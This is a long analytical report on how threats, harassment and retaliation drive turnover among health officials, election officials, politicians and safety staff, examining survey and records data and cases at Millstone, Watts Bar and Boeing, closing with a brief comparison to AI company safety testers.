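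Harassment of health departments has probably become less common since then, but by less than a direct comparison of the survey figures suggests. *When Protecting the Public's Health Turns into Threats Against Public Health* (Davis, Perkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that three in ten departments told NACCHO in spring 2024 that they had been harassed during 2023. The earlier figure was seven in ten, but it covered the 31 months from March 2020 to September 2022. If 30% of departments were harassed each year, and chance alone decided which ones, about 60% would be harassed at least once in 31 months, compared with the 70% reported. The 60% estimate would be lower if the same departments were targeted repeatedly, as seems likely.

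In 2023, after the worst years had passed, nearly three-quarters of the departments that experienced harassment received no protection from anyone. Only 15% of small departments got protection from a local body such as the police or county government, compared with 47% of large ones. Across all departments, 6% reported that political pressure had led to resignations, reassignments or firings during the year.

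The newest national data on public health workers' plans to leave don't cover harassment. Robins, Popalis and colleagues (2025), in *Surveying the State and Local Government Public Health Workforce*, explain that PH WINS shifted its focus in 2024 from harassment and trauma to well-being, flexibility and benefits. The de Beaumont Foundation's *PH WINS Pulse Check* (2026) went to 13,486 people who had taken part in 2024, and 4,827 of them answered in March 2026. One in four planned to leave their organisation within a year, about the same as in 2024. Their reasons included a lack of opportunities for advancement (42%) and job instability (22%, up from 11% in 2024). Of all respondents, 47% said that outside politics was harming their unit's work. These figures suggest that political pressure can affect staff through budgets and job cuts even without harassment from strangers.

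### Election officials

The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, surveys local election officials every year. For its *Local Election Officials Survey 2026*, it invited 8,760 officials between January 27 and February 26, and 834 answered. It found that 32% had experienced threats, harassment or abuse because of their job. The figure was 38% in the *Local Election Officials Survey 2025*, which 858 of 8,491 invited officials answered.

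These totals cover very different experiences. In both years, pop-up messages defined the terms for respondents. Abuse included demeaning comments or gestures that upset or belittle someone, and harassment meant persistent, unwanted behaviour that causes distress or fear, such as stalking. A threat had to communicate an intention to harm the official or people close to them. The Brennan Center's *Survey Finds Election Officials Remain Concerned About Safety, Lack of Government Support* (2026) gives a figure of 14% for threats alone. Of the officials who had been threatened, 65% had received a threat in person, most often at the office.

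The fall from 38% to 32% is larger than the four points or so that random sampling could easily produce. However, it could reflect harassed officials leaving their jobs rather than election work becoming safer. The published findings describe what officials "have experienced" because of their job, without limiting it to the past year. If respondents answered for their whole time in the job, a quiet year could not by itself lower the figure, because someone threatened in 2020 would still say yes in 2026. But replacing six harassed officials in every hundred with people who had never been harassed would produce the whole fall.

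The low response rate is a bigger problem, since about one in ten invited officials answered each year. The Brennan Center weights its results by region and jurisdiction size, but this can't correct for harassed officials being more or less likely to answer than others in similar jurisdictions. If they were twice as likely to answer, as threatened workers were in the Delaware follow-up, the true figure for 2026 would be about 19%. If they were half as likely, perhaps because they feared exposure or were too busy, it would be about 48%. Both figures fall outside the survey's margin of error of three percentage points.

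In 2025, officials did not tell law enforcement about nearly two in five threats. Police records would therefore undercount threats, and even a flawed anonymous survey is likely to give a better count.

More than half of the election officials surveyed in 2026 worried that threats, harassment and intimidation would make it harder to keep or recruit election workers. Half also worried about political leaders interfering with their work, and 45% were concerned about politically motivated investigations. The finding on retention and recruitment reflects what officials expect to happen to others, and an official could have all of these worries without planning to leave. Respondents' main reasons for doing the job were to serve their communities and keep elections running smoothly.

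Portland State University's Local Election Official Survey is better designed to find out why people leave. EVIC, the university's elections research centre, has run it seven times since 2018. It asks officials about threats and any staff departures that resulted from them, whether they intend to leave and why, and whether they are eligible to retire. Researchers could therefore compare threatened and unthreatened officials who are equally close to retirement, which would remove retirement as one of the main alternative explanations. Not every wave includes these questions, so it is harder to follow changes from year to year.

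The reasons people give for leaving can be unreliable. Someone who lists workload, pay and threats may not know whether they would have left over just two of them. An official might also cite family or retirement rather than admit being frightened.

### The people who are missing

Workplace surveys go to people who still have the job. During the 2024 round of PH WINS, health departments updated their staff lists so that the organisers could remove employees who had left without answering. This is a sensible way to calculate a response rate, but it makes people who left because of harassment the least likely to be counted.

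Suppose an agency has 100 employees and 40 of them are harassed. Over the next year, 20 of the 40 quit, along with 6 of the other 60. A survey of the 74 who remain will find that 20 of them, or 27%, have been harassed, compared with 40% of the original staff. The survey will also underestimate how much harassment makes people want to leave, because those who most wanted to leave have already gone.

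Asking the remaining staff about former colleagues only partly solves the problem. In the March 2022 survey of public health workers, 74% knew colleagues who had left public health or were considering it. That figure doesn't show how many people left. If a director resigns and 50 staff remain in the department, all 50 can truthfully say they know someone who left.

The number of people who plan to leave can also differ greatly from the number who do. Some people who intend to resign never find another job, while others leave unexpectedly after a bad month or a good offer. Of the public health employees working in 2017, 28% were considering leaving, but 46% had left their organisations by 2021, according to the de Beaumont Foundation. Many people could have changed their minds in those four years, so the gap does not show that they misjudged their own intentions.

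## What staff turnover records show

Records of who held a job, and when, show how many people left rather than how many planned to. The largest set covers American election officials. Ferrer, Thompson and Orey (2024) traced 18,644 chief local election officials in 6,290 counties, cities and towns in *Election Official Turnover Rates from 2000–2024*, a report for the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank. Because their data start two decades before the 2020 election, researchers can estimate how many officials would have left without the threats that followed it.

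### Counting departures

The researchers identified who ran the November general election in each office in every even-numbered year, mostly from state directories and election results. They counted an office as having turned over if someone else had run the election four years earlier. Most election officials are women, and a clerk who changed her surname could look like a new person, so the researchers checked similar names before recording a departure.

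| Four years ending in | Offices with a new chief official |
|---|---|
| 2004 | 28% |
| 2008 | 31% |
| 2018 | 32–33% |
| 2020 | 34% |
| 2022 | 39% |
| 2024 | 41% |

The 2024 figure comes from an update reported in States Newsroom's *Turnover among election officials reaches new high, report finds* (2025). An early count in January 2024, which left out the last ten months of the cycle, had suggested that turnover was falling.

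Comparing 2020 with 2024 misses some of the worst upheaval. Cochise County in Arizona had five elections directors in about two and a half years, one of them interim, but the comparison counts only one change. It also gives every office equal weight, so Los Angeles County counts the same as a single Wisconsin municipal clerk's office. Wisconsin's municipal clerks make up about 30% of the offices with complete records. The national rate therefore reflects small offices more than the offices that serve most voters.

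### How many departures were extra

Suppose that 30% of 1,000 election offices normally change hands in four years, and that 40% do so after a wave of threats. That is 400 departures instead of 300, so the threats can account for at most 100 departures. If turnover was already rising and would have reached 36% without the threats, they can account for at most 40.

The limit is too low if other causes of departure weakened at the same time. If 20 officials who would normally have retired stayed on to see their offices through a crisis, a new cause could have driven out 120 people while total departures rose by only 100. Threats can also change when people leave. If they push an official to retire in 2023 instead of 2026, the records show an extra departure in the first period and one fewer in the next.

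Between 2004 and 2020, turnover rose by an average of 1.6 percentage points every four years. Ferrer and colleagues calculate that this trend would have put turnover at about 35% in 2022. Extending it two more years gives about 36% for 2024.

| | Expected | Observed | Extra departures per 1,000 offices | Extra as a share of all departures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example with a flat baseline | 30% | 40% | 100 | 25% |
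| All offices, 2018–2022 | 35% | 39% | 40 | 10% |
| All offices, 2020–2024 | 36% | 41% | 50 | 12% |
| Large jurisdictions, 2018–2022 | 35% | 46% | 110 | 24% |

Nationally, about one in eight departures between 2020 and 2024 was extra. The two periods overlap, so their extra departures can't be added together. The later period is the better test of what followed the 2020 election because half of the earlier period had passed before voting began.

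Some of the extra turnover may be due to chance. Turnover was 2.6 points above its earlier trend in 2016, well before the threats that followed the 2020 election. The 4-point gap in 2022 was the largest in the study period, but not by a wide margin.

The same data on election official turnover have supported both calm and alarming headlines. In 2024, the Bipartisan Policy Center's *New Data Provides Insights into Twenty Years of Election Official Turnover* described "only a slight uptick" after 2020. Connecticut Public's 2025 headline, *Voting officials are leaving their jobs at the highest rate in decades*, was also accurate. Turnover had reached a record, but about 8 of the 13 percentage points it had gained since 2004 fit the earlier trend.

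### Where turnover rose

In jurisdictions with at least 100,000 voting-age residents, turnover averaged about 35% from 2004 to 2020, with no lasting rise, then jumped to 46% in 2022 and was still nearly 46% in 2024. In smaller jurisdictions, it rose gradually from 27% in 2004 to 40% in 2024. Officials in large jurisdictions also report harassment most often, so the sudden jump there fits the view that hostility drove officials to leave.

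But only about 7% of offices are that large. About 45 of the roughly 240 extra departures nationwide in 2018–2022 were in large jurisdictions. Those departures affect more voters, since about 80% of Americans live in places with at least 100,000 residents.

Turnover also rose more in closely contested states, from 33% in 2018 to 40% in 2022, compared with a rise from 32% to 37% in other states. If turnover in the contested states would otherwise have risen by the same amount as in the rest, being contested added about 2 points, or 20 departures per 1,000 offices. Ferrer and colleagues caution that chance, or the larger populations of contested jurisdictions, could explain a gap of this size. The comparison could also understate the total effect of threats, because officials in safe states received them too.

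Turnover among election officials recently jumped more sharply in places that Joe Biden won in 2020 than in places that Donald Trump won, where it had been rising steadily for years. The difference remained among jurisdictions of similar size. The researchers suggest that people who believed the election was fraudulent may have focused on officials in places Biden won.

In the most direct test of whether threats increase turnover, Ferrer and colleagues matched their records to a 2023 survey that asked officials whether they had been harassed or threatened, or had heard of someone retiring because of it. Turnover was similar in places with more and less reported harassment, which counts against threats being a leading cause. But if threats had driven out a clerk before 2023, her successor would have answered the survey and might have reported no harassment, which would hide a real effect.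 The researchers do not treat the result as final.

The Texas figures are another reason for caution about blaming threats for turnover. The Texas Tribune's *About 40% of Texas election administrators leave their job each presidential election* (2024) reports that turnover among these administrators went from 28% in 2004 to 44% in 2008, fell to 30% in 2012 and has held at about 40% since 2016. The state had no clear jump after 2020, and its earlier swings were larger than the national increase. Someone who compared only 2012 and 2022 could easily attribute to threats a rise that was complete by 2016.

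### Half the counties in the West

*Turning the Tide on Turnover*, from the election policy campaign group Issue One, found that 50% of counties across 11 western states lost at least one chief election official between November 2020 and November 2025, with more than 250 people leaving in total.

This figure covers five years and has no earlier period for comparison, but the national trend provides a rough baseline. If 36% of offices change hands in four years, 64% do not, and at the same pace 57% would remain unchanged after five years. About 43% of counties would therefore have a new official at the national rate, which leaves about 7 points to explain. The difference may be smaller, because Arizona usually has two chief officials per county and Issue One counted a county if either left. It also counted five counties that moved election duties to a different office.

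*The High Cost of High Turnover*, an earlier Issue One report by Van Voorhis, Minkin and colleagues, contrasted the 40% of western officials who had left by September 2023 with annual turnover of about 20% in state and local government. But the 40% built up over almost three years, and a workforce that lost 20% of its people every year would lose nearly half of them in three years. The two figures are also hard to compare because the government figure includes junior jobs, which may change hands several times while a chief official stays in place.

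Some of the regional patterns match the national ones. In counties where the 2020 presidential margin was 5 points or less, 80% had a new official, compared with 40% of counties where the margin was more than 50 points. Turnover was 60% in counties with more than 500,000 people and 45% in small ones. These gaps may partly predate 2020, because large jurisdictions already had higher turnover than small ones in most earlier cycles.

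Issue One also reports that 53 officials left in the year after the 2024 election, compared with 55 in the year after the 2020 election. These totals don't reliably show whether pressure on officials has changed, because 14 of the 53 were county clerks in New Mexico who had reached their term limits, and some of the 55 may also have been term-limited clerks there. Votebeat's *Half of Western U.S. counties have lost top election officials since 2020* (2026) took the similar totals as a sign that departures had not slowed.

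### Reasons on paper and reasons in interviews

About 76% of the western departures were voluntary, 13% were due to term limits and 5% followed an election defeat. The rest were mostly dismissals, reorganisations and deaths. Votebeat attributes the turnover largely to stress, threats and burnout, but the voluntary departures also include people who left for other reasons, such as taking state jobs. Phil McGrane left Ada County, Idaho, to run successfully for secretary of state, and Dena Dawson left Lane County, Oregon, to become the state's elections director.

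It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and overlook threats that may have contributed to a departure. Joe Gloria, who ran elections in Las Vegas, left for a job at an association of election professionals, and a personnel file could list that as an ordinary career move. He has described threatening calls to his son, who shares his name, and a period when police came to his house every hour. Nichol Scribner, a county clerk in Montana, cited both threats and continuing health problems when she resigned, so a form that allows only one reason for leaving could not record her case accurately.

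Issue One's figures for the 11 states add up to 152 officials with fixed terms who left voluntarily, 93 of them (61%) before their terms ended. This suggests that something was pushing people out, because those who just want to move on can often wait for the next election. But without a figure from before 2020, nobody can say whether 61% is unusual.

Fear among election officials appears more widespread in surveys than in turnover figures. Portland State University's *How Are The Stewards of Democracy Doing* reports that, in 2024, 14% of local election officials had considered leaving over safety in the past year. That would be 140 people in 1,000 offices, compared with about 50 extra departures from all causes over four years. Most of the 140 must therefore have stayed, left after November 2024 or been likely to leave anyway for other reasons.

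Some of those who left have gone back to running elections elsewhere. Tommy Gong stepped down in San Luis Obispo County, California, in 2021, after party activists demanded an audit and a speaker at a public meeting suggested he might belong to the Chinese Communist Party. In July 2025 Lane County, Oregon, hired him to run its elections. Such moves are rare. Ferrer and colleagues found only 127 cases since 2000 of a chief official taking a similar post elsewhere in the same state, about 1% of all changes.

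### Lost experience

The officials who had left their jobs in the western states by September 2023 took more than 1,800 years of combined experience with them. In their counties, the typical chief official's experience fell from about eight years to one. Nationally, the share of chief officials with at least six years in the role fell from 60% in 2006 to 53% in 2022 and 47% in 2024.

New chiefs have often worked in elections before. Connecticut Public reported that close to 60% of replacements had worked in elections and almost 80% in government. In large jurisdictions, survey data suggest that officials who took over after 2022 had already spent an average of 11 years in the field. The loss of experience is therefore smaller than the drop from eight years to one implies. These figures don't show whether threats deter the ablest candidates, as the model in *Plata o Plomo?* predicts, because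 they measure experience rather than ability and don't compare these replacements with those of earlier decades.

Who takes over can matter more than how long they have served. In Shasta County, California, a clerk who had served for nearly 20 years retired in 2024. She had heart failure and said she needed to reduce stress. Her successor resigned within a year, also for health reasons. The county board then appointed Clint Curtis, who, according to Issue One, has embraced fringe theories associated with the election denial movement. In a turnover rate, this would look the same as a routine vacancy that the county had filled.

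### Retirement, workload, pay and politics

Age strongly predicts who leaves. Of the officials aged 65 or older in a 2020 survey, 62% had left by early 2024, compared with 36% of those aged 50 to 65. The workforce has also aged. About 63% of officials were 50 or over in surveys from 2004 to 2008, compared with 74% in 2020.

Ageing explains the slow rise better than the recent jump. Turnover is 26 points higher in the older age group than in the younger one, so moving 4% of the workforce into the older group adds about 1 point to overall turnover. To produce the 5 extra points seen in 2024, about 19% of the workforce would have had to join the older group, on top of the shift already included in the old trend. That is implausible in a few years, but the pandemic may have led some older officials to retire sooner.

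Workload, a popular explanation for turnover, has less support than one might expect. In *The Effect of Workload on Public Official Retention*, Ferrer found no statistically significant relationship between changes in turnover and changes in the number of election days each office ran between 2014 and 2020. His estimates suggest that an extra election day is unlikely to raise two-year turnover by more than about 1 percentage point. But his data end in 2020, and the number of election days is a crude measure of work. It leaves out lawsuits, records requests and hours spent answering accusations of fraud, which can increase even when the number of elections doesn't.

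Low pay probably contributes to turnover, but it can't explain a sudden change by itself unless pay got worse or other jobs became more attractive. Michigan Public (2024) lists chronically low pay and scarce resources among the long-standing causes, along with laws that change quickly and add new duties. Americans in all kinds of jobs quit at record rates in 2021 and 2022, and some election officials whom nobody had threatened may have left as part of that wider trend. A fair test would compare turnover among election officials with turnover among other county officials of similar age and pay, such as treasurers, over the same years.

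Portland State University's *From Scarcity to Safety* finds that safety concerns and scarce resources both make officials more likely to say they want to leave. Officials who were strongly committed to public service and felt capable and in control at work were especially sensitive to safety concerns. Commitment may therefore do less than employers hope to keep intimidated officials from leaving, although the study measured intentions, not departures.

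Politics is the hardest of these causes to separate from intimidation. In Lincoln County, Montana, three officials resigned on the same day in March 2023. One blamed tension with county commissioners who repeated national claims of election fraud. The commissioners' behaviour would not count as a threat in most surveys, and police protection would not have helped.

### Health officials and the CDC

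The best-known count of departures among health officials comes from Kaiser Health News and the Associated Press. In *Major exodus among public health officials during pandemic*, Pezenik and Romero (2021) reported that more than 180 state and local leaders resigned, retired or were fired between April 2020 and early February 2021. One in eight Americans lived in a community that had lost its local health leader.

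The count of 180 departures in ten months comes without a figure for an ordinary year, although experts called it the largest exodus in the history of American public health. With about 2,500 departments, it would be roughly 7% of leaders. At that pace, leaders would stay about 12 years on average, which doesn't clearly indicate a crisis. The true number was probably higher, since reporters could miss quiet retirements in small counties. Larger communities seem to have lost leaders more often, because about 12% of the population lost a leader while at most about 7% of departments did.

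NACCHO's chief executive looked into why its members were leaving and named politics as the top reason, meaning constant pressure from the public and elected officials. Individual accounts show why it helps to distinguish between these two sources of pressure. Nick Baldetti, who resigned as a health director in Kansas, had police patrolling his home after someone left threats on the doorstep. Aimee Sisson also received threats, but she left Placer County, California, after its supervisors ended the local COVID-19 emergency against her advice. Better security might have kept Baldetti in his job, but it probably would not have kept Sisson, who said she no longer felt able to do the work she had been hired for.

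In 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) went through violence, mass layoffs and political conflict. In March, the government announced that it would cut about 2,400 of the agency's jobs. On August 8, a gunman who blamed a COVID-19 vaccine for his health problems fired hundreds of rounds at the CDC's Atlanta headquarters and killed a police officer. Less than three weeks later, the White House dismissed the agency's director, and several senior officials resigned in protest at political interference. More layoff notices followed in October.

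A fall in the CDC's total staff is therefore almost no evidence of the shooting's effect. To separate the causes, researchers would need, at minimum, monthly resignation counts for each workplace, with layoffs excluded. Suppose annual resignations rose from 8% to 14% in Atlanta and from 8% to 12% at the agency's other sites. The 4-point rise at the other sites would reflect layoffs, politics and any fear that spread beyond Atlanta. The additional 2-point rise in Atlanta would be an estimate of the shooting's local effect.

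Even this estimate could be wrong. The layoffs fell more heavily on some programmes than others, and those programmes are in different cities. People who expect to be laid off may resign early and be counted as leaving voluntarily. A frightened employee who was about to quit may also be laid off first, and so not be counted as a resignation.

### Following officials after an attack

Research on Italian mayors comes closest to following attacked and unattacked officials over time. *Attacking Women or their Policies* (Daniele, Dipoppa and Pulejo, 2023) uses 12 years of records of threats and violence against local politicians, which an Italian nonprofit compiled from police reports and other sources.

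Researchers compared women and men who narrowly won mayoral elections against an opponent of the other gender. Chance largely decides who wins such a close race, so the towns and the mayors should otherwise be similar on average. The women were attacked about three times as often as the men. The gap remained when the researchers excluded attacks that victims had reported to the police themselves, so it does not come from women being more willing to report attacks.

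Daniele and colleagues also found that attacks did not make women more likely than men to resign before the end of their terms, but that attacked women were significantly less likely than attacked men to run for mayor again. The difference was large enough that, without attacks, the women in the sample would have stayed in politics at the same rate as the men. The researchers call this evidence suggestive.

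Because the study compares women with men, it can't measure the total effect of an attack. If attacks made both sexes equally likely to resign early, it would find no difference. The results suggest that a count of mid-term resignations can miss people who serve out their terms and then give up, since their departures look like ordinary retirements. American election records could contain similar cases. In nearly all the western states that Issue One studied, departures peaked in the year after the 2022 midterms, when many terms ended.

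In Sweden, researchers have surveyed far more politicians but have mostly asked about plans to leave politics. *Representation at Risk* draws on 23,000 responses from elected officials across three survey waves. Officials with immigrant backgrounds reported more violence of every kind than their colleagues and were significantly more likely to consider leaving politics because of harassment. This was especially true of women with immigrant backgrounds.

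The Swedish National Council for Crime Prevention (Brå) runs a separate survey. According to BSS/AFP (2025), about 7,500 of 13,300 sampled politicians answered, and 25.4% had experienced threats, harassment, violence, vandalism or theft in 2024. Brå's *Var fjärde utsatt politiker överväger att lämna sina politiska uppdrag* (2025) reports that a quarter of those affected had considered giving up all their posts, or about 6% of everyone who answered. Anna-Karin Hatt resigned as leader of Sweden's Centre Party in October 2025 after five months, saying that threats had left her feeling unsafe. Researchers could find out how many of that 6% actually leave by matching the survey answers to candidate lists, which show who stands again.

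## Retaliation cases in nuclear power, aviation and finance

Turnover records show that someone left, but not what a manager did beforehand or what colleagues concluded from it. Official inquiries can uncover some of this because investigators can demand documents and question witnesses. Investigators have done so in nuclear power, aviation and finance, where employees have suffered retaliation for raising concerns.

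### An engineer at Millstone

In the 1990s Northeast Utilities ran the three reactors at Millstone, a nuclear power station on the Connecticut coast. In March 1992 George Galatis, an engineer at the company, was looking up the specifications of a replacement part for the system that cools used fuel. He came to believe that Northeast was breaking its licence by moving all of a reactor's fuel into the storage pool during refuelling, instead of only part of it.

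After two years of arguing inside the company, Galatis went to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects nuclear plants. By his account in Time's *Nuclear Warriors*, his performance rating then fell, the company sent his personnel file to its lawyers, and meetings went silent when he walked in. A vice president told the magazine he knew of no such harassment.

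The NRC rejected Galatis's petition in October 1995. Time reported that two months later the NRC's inspector general found that Northeast had been unloading fuel improperly for 20 years, and that NRC inspectors at the plant had known about the practice without realising it was a violation. Galatis left in 1996 with a severance agreement. He had been right about the licence, but the danger was harder to judge. NRC staff surveyed plants and found that 15 might have departed from their commitments in the same way. They also noted that unloading the whole core can be good for safety.

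### Why motive is hard to prove

The NRC's *Report of Review* (1999) re-examined three sets of complaints from Millstone employees. To establish retaliation, the review team needed evidence that the employee had raised a safety concern, that the employer knew about it, that the employer then harmed the employee, and that the concern contributed to the decision to do so. There are usually records of the first three. Managers rarely admit to the fourth, so investigators have to infer it.

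One complaint came from two supervisors whom the company demoted in a reorganisation in November 1993. Both had strong appraisals, and both had raised controversial safety issues with the vice president who oversaw the process days before the announcement. The managers choosing the new supervisors did not have appraisals to consult and apparently considered only people whom one of them proposed. They seem not to have considered these two, so no manager had to give a reason for rejecting them. The team concluded that the supervisors' safety work had influenced the outcome.

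Another supervisor said his boss had threatened to fire him and a subordinate if work on a safety system prolonged a shutdown. He reported the threat to senior managers, and about nine months later the company dismissed him for poor performance. His appraisals had been spotless until 1994, and the company's main example of poor performance was an incident from when he was on holiday. The team found that the stated reason was a pretext.

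The third complaint failed. Three employees who had raised concerns were among 102 people laid off in January 1996, but their peers confirmed that they had performed poorly. The team could not compare their scores with those of colleagues who kept their jobs, because the other score sheets had been destroyed.

The team upheld the 1993 complaint more than five years after the demotions, and the company had still done nothing to make amends to the two supervisors. The team recommended no further penalty, on the grounds that Millstone had since reformed. NRC records released in 2024 show that the agency nevertheless issued notices of violation in April 1999, one of them for deliberate discrimination by an executive.

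### The order that kept Millstone shut

Retaliation against a few people affected the whole plant. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Safety Culture* (2017), the owner, an independent contractor and NRC inspectors all concluded that safety problems had built up because workers feared punishment for reporting them. The company's own reviews had described the problem since 1991.

Many employees had bypassed their managers, making an average of 42 allegations a year to the NRC. The agency did not always take them seriously. According to a published summary of its internal review (NRC, 1996), some of its staff saw allegations as a burden that distracted from more important work. Most of the allegations had little safety significance, but a few turned out to matter, and it was hard to know in advance which ones.

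The NRC's *Order Requiring Independent Third-Party Oversight* (1996) made better treatment of employees a condition of restarting any of Millstone's three reactors, which had already shut down, one for refuelling and two for equipment faults. The company had to write a plan for handling employees' concerns and preventing retaliation, and pay an outside organisation, approved by the NRC, to oversee it. The organisation's members had to have no previous involvement in the Millstone activities they would check. They had to send their findings to the company and the NRC at the same time, so that the company could not soften them first. Employees who did not want to approach the company or the NRC could take a safety concern to the overseer, which would pass it to the NRC and limit who learned their names.

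The company hired Little Harbor Consultants. The contract barred the consultants from other work for the company until 12 months after the order ended, so that they would not be tempted to write flattering reports to win future jobs.

At Millstone, the office that handled employee concerns grew from three or four full-time staff to about 25. Even so, in the summer of 1997, months after the reforms began, the company took action against two contractors in the motor-operated valve department. It later decided that these actions were inappropriate and reversed them. It then set up a board of senior managers to review proposed reprimands, demotions and dismissals before they took effect, checking whether they were retaliatory or might discourage others from raising concerns.

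### How the NRC judged recovery

The company had to meet four tests before restart: employees were willing to raise concerns, managers dealt with them effectively, the concerns office resolved those that managers had not, and managers could find and fix problems in departments where people were still afraid. Little Harbor rated 12 features of the plant's safety culture on a colour scale from red to green. Its ratings drew on interviews with workers from every department, 239 in the summer of 1997 and 298 in February 1998.

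*Selected Issues Related to Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station Unit 3* (Callan, 1998) also reports how many concerns the company and the NRC received.

| | 1996 | 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Concerns raised with the company | 96 | 199 |
| Share of these that proved justified | 55% | 55% |
| Allegations made to the NRC | 71 | 74 |
| Company's share of all reports | 57% | 73% |

Employees at Millstone seem to have become more willing to tell their own managers about real problems. Reports to the company doubled, and the share that proved justified stayed the same. These figures can't prove the change, because the extra staff may also have become better at recording concerns, and some people may have reported the same problem to both the company and the NRC. The NRC's numbers alone show no improvement, since it received more allegations about Millstone in 1997 than about any other nuclear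 site in the country.

Other indicators were less useful. The number of departments and groups listed as trouble spots fell from 33 to nine, but the company had stopped listing new ones if it caught the problem early. Employees' average rating of their managers, on a scale from 1 to 8, rose from 4.7 in November 1996 to 5.7 in June 1997 and 5.8 that November. A site-wide average can easily miss retaliation in one small group, and this one rose even though the valve department incident happened between the last two surveys.

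The NRC let Unit 3 restart in the summer of 1998 and ended the oversight in March 1999. In *Closure of Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight*, Travers (1999) recommended ending it but warned that the programmes were still somewhat fragile.

The Millstone case suggests that a regulator can change how a company treats its critics by barring it from operating until that treatment improves. The review team calculated that each of the two upheld complaints could have brought a $176,000 civil penalty. By comparison, repairs to the three reactors cost at least $1 billion, according to Christianity Today, and lost revenue during the shutdown helped push the owner close to bankruptcy. The case doesn't show which reform helped most, because the new managers, the larger concerns office, the review board and the outside overseer all arrived within about a year of one another.

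### Detecting a chilled work environment at Watts Bar

The NRC distinguishes between a chilling effect on one person or a few and a "chilled work environment", in which a group of employees or a plant's whole workforce has become reluctant to raise concerns. On March 23, 2016, it told the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility, that it had found such an environment among the operators at the utility's Watts Bar plant.

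The NRC first compares plants by the number of allegations it receives, then sorts the allegations by who made them, whether they involve harassment and whether they proved justified. The Watts Bar plant was among the five with the most allegations in early fiscal 1996 (NRC, 1997). Its employees made 54 reports between 2012 and 2015, the second-highest total in the country, according to *Watts Bar Leads the Nation with Most Nuclear Plant Safety Complaints* (2016).

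A high number of allegations is only a reason to look closer. TVA's Sequoyah plant had the second-highest number in the country in 2016, but TVA's inspector general interviewed its operators and found that they generally felt free to raise concerns. A low number is also inconclusive, because frightened employees may not report to anyone.

At Watts Bar, inspectors began a closer review in late 2015. They interviewed staff and checked whether the plant's own systems for recording faults and handling employee concerns had picked up the problem. The NRC's *Chilled Work Environment for Raising and Addressing Safety Concerns* (2016) concluded that operators feared retaliation, that people outside the control room had unduly influenced it, and that management had not fully acted on the warnings in its own records. Although the NRC had found no serious safety violation, it could act on the operators'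 belief that they could be punished, without having to prove that any manager had punished anyone. This is why it could act within months, while individual cases at Millstone took years.

Consultants working for the inspector general reviewed more than 400 interviews for TVA OIG's *Request for Final Action* (2017). At a meeting of about 100 people before a refuelling shutdown, a senior manager reportedly asked whether anyone doubted they could finish in 30 days, and said that anyone who did should leave. Some took this to mean leaving the company. An executive said operators would lose their "pocket veto" over the schedule. In one workshop, some employees refused to answer interviewers' questions, and one turned his badge around to hide his name.

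Fear can also distort the surveys meant to detect it. One manager said a senior leader had told him to discipline a subordinate for failing to control how his staff answered a survey. In a 2013 survey by a firm with experience in the nuclear industry, Watts Bar ranked in the bottom tenth of the industry for safety culture. In 2015 TVA used a different firm, which had no record of assessing nuclear safety culture, and cited the results as a sign of improvement. The consultants could not find out why TVA had switched.

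A 2009 order, issued after a retaliation case at another TVA plant, already required TVA to review proposed punishments in advance for retaliation and chilling effects, much as Millstone's review board did. The NRC (2017) found that Watts Bar had failed to carry out this review properly from November 2014 to August 2016, a period that includes the months when the environment deteriorated. Unlike the review at Watts Bar, Millstone's board had an outside overseer, and the plant's restart depended on the result.

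TVA answered the 2016 letter with 51 corrective actions. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Watts Bar Lacks a Proper Safety Culture* pointed out that none of them concerned upper management. TVA's managers questioned the consultants' methods and called some of their evidence out of date, but accepted that the chilled environment existed and that management had helped create it.

In September 2016 inspectors found that conditions among the operators had improved but that other departments also had problems. Allegations to the NRC rose from about two a month in the first eight months of 2016 to four a month in the last four. The inspector general took this as a bad sign. NRC staff had not interpreted a high count at Millstone that way, partly because managers there were urging employees to speak up and the company was receiving far more concerns than the NRC was. Without knowing how many concerns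 the company received at Watts Bar, we can't tell whether the increase reflected more fear of managers or more confidence in speaking up. The NRC issued a new order in 2017 and was still reviewing the plant's progress in October 2018, according to the Southeast Compact Commission's *Public Meeting Held re Safety Concerns at Watts Bar Nuclear Power Plant*.

### Boeing employees who certify Boeing aircraft

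The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few engineers to check every detail of a new airliner, so it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. At Boeing these employees, called unit members, decide whether designs and finished aircraft meet federal rules. Boeing pays them and ranks their performance. Until 2009 the FAA appointed such employees, and they reported to it directly. Since then Boeing has selected them, and they have reported through the company.

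Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people and led Congress to investigate how the FAA had approved the aircraft. The House transportation committee's investigators obtained a 2016 internal Boeing survey. Of the certification staff who answered, 39% perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. The survey does not show how often staff approved something they should have rejected.

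In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It made it illegal for supervisors at airliner manufacturers to interfere with unit members, whether by harassing, berating or threatening them or by giving them duties that conflict with their certification work. The FAA must now approve each unit member and assign its own specialists to advise them.

The act also set up an expert panel, which reported in February 2024 after more than 250 interviews and a review of seven surveys. The panel found that Boeing had reduced opportunities for retaliation by reorganising the management of its unit members, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and the rankings used to decide layoffs. Some employees doubted that they could use Boeing's reporting systems safely.

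In a dispute that became public in April 2024, the engineers' union said that two unit members had insisted in 2022 that Boeing redo some analysis of its 777 and 787 jets to take account of new FAA guidance. Managers objected, but the FAA backed the engineers after months of argument and Boeing did the work. Both engineers then received identical negative performance reviews. Boeing said it had investigated and found no evidence of retaliation. As with the demotions at Millstone, whether this was retaliation depends on why managers made an ordinary personnel decision.

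The 2020 law has not ended direct pressure either. In September 2025 the FAA proposed $3.1 million in fines against Boeing for a series of safety violations. The agency alleged that in one of them, a Boeing employee pressed a unit member to sign off a 737 MAX so that it could be delivered on schedule, even though the unit member had found that it did not meet the standards. The unit member's objection is on record, which is some evidence that the protections work, but nobody knows how many unit members gave in without leaving a record. The same month, the FAA began letting Boeing issue final safety certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft again, in alternate weeks, after years of issuing them all itself.

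Safety testers employed by an AI company are in a similar position, since their findings can delay a launch and the company that wants to launch decides their pay and promotion. Boeing's unit members are better protected because the authority they use belongs to the FAA, which can back them in a dispute or take the authority away from the company, and has done both. An AI company's testers have no such regulator to back them unless a law or an agreement provides one. The company can also overrule them without breaking any rule, whereas Boeing can't legally deliver an airliner that lacks a certificate.

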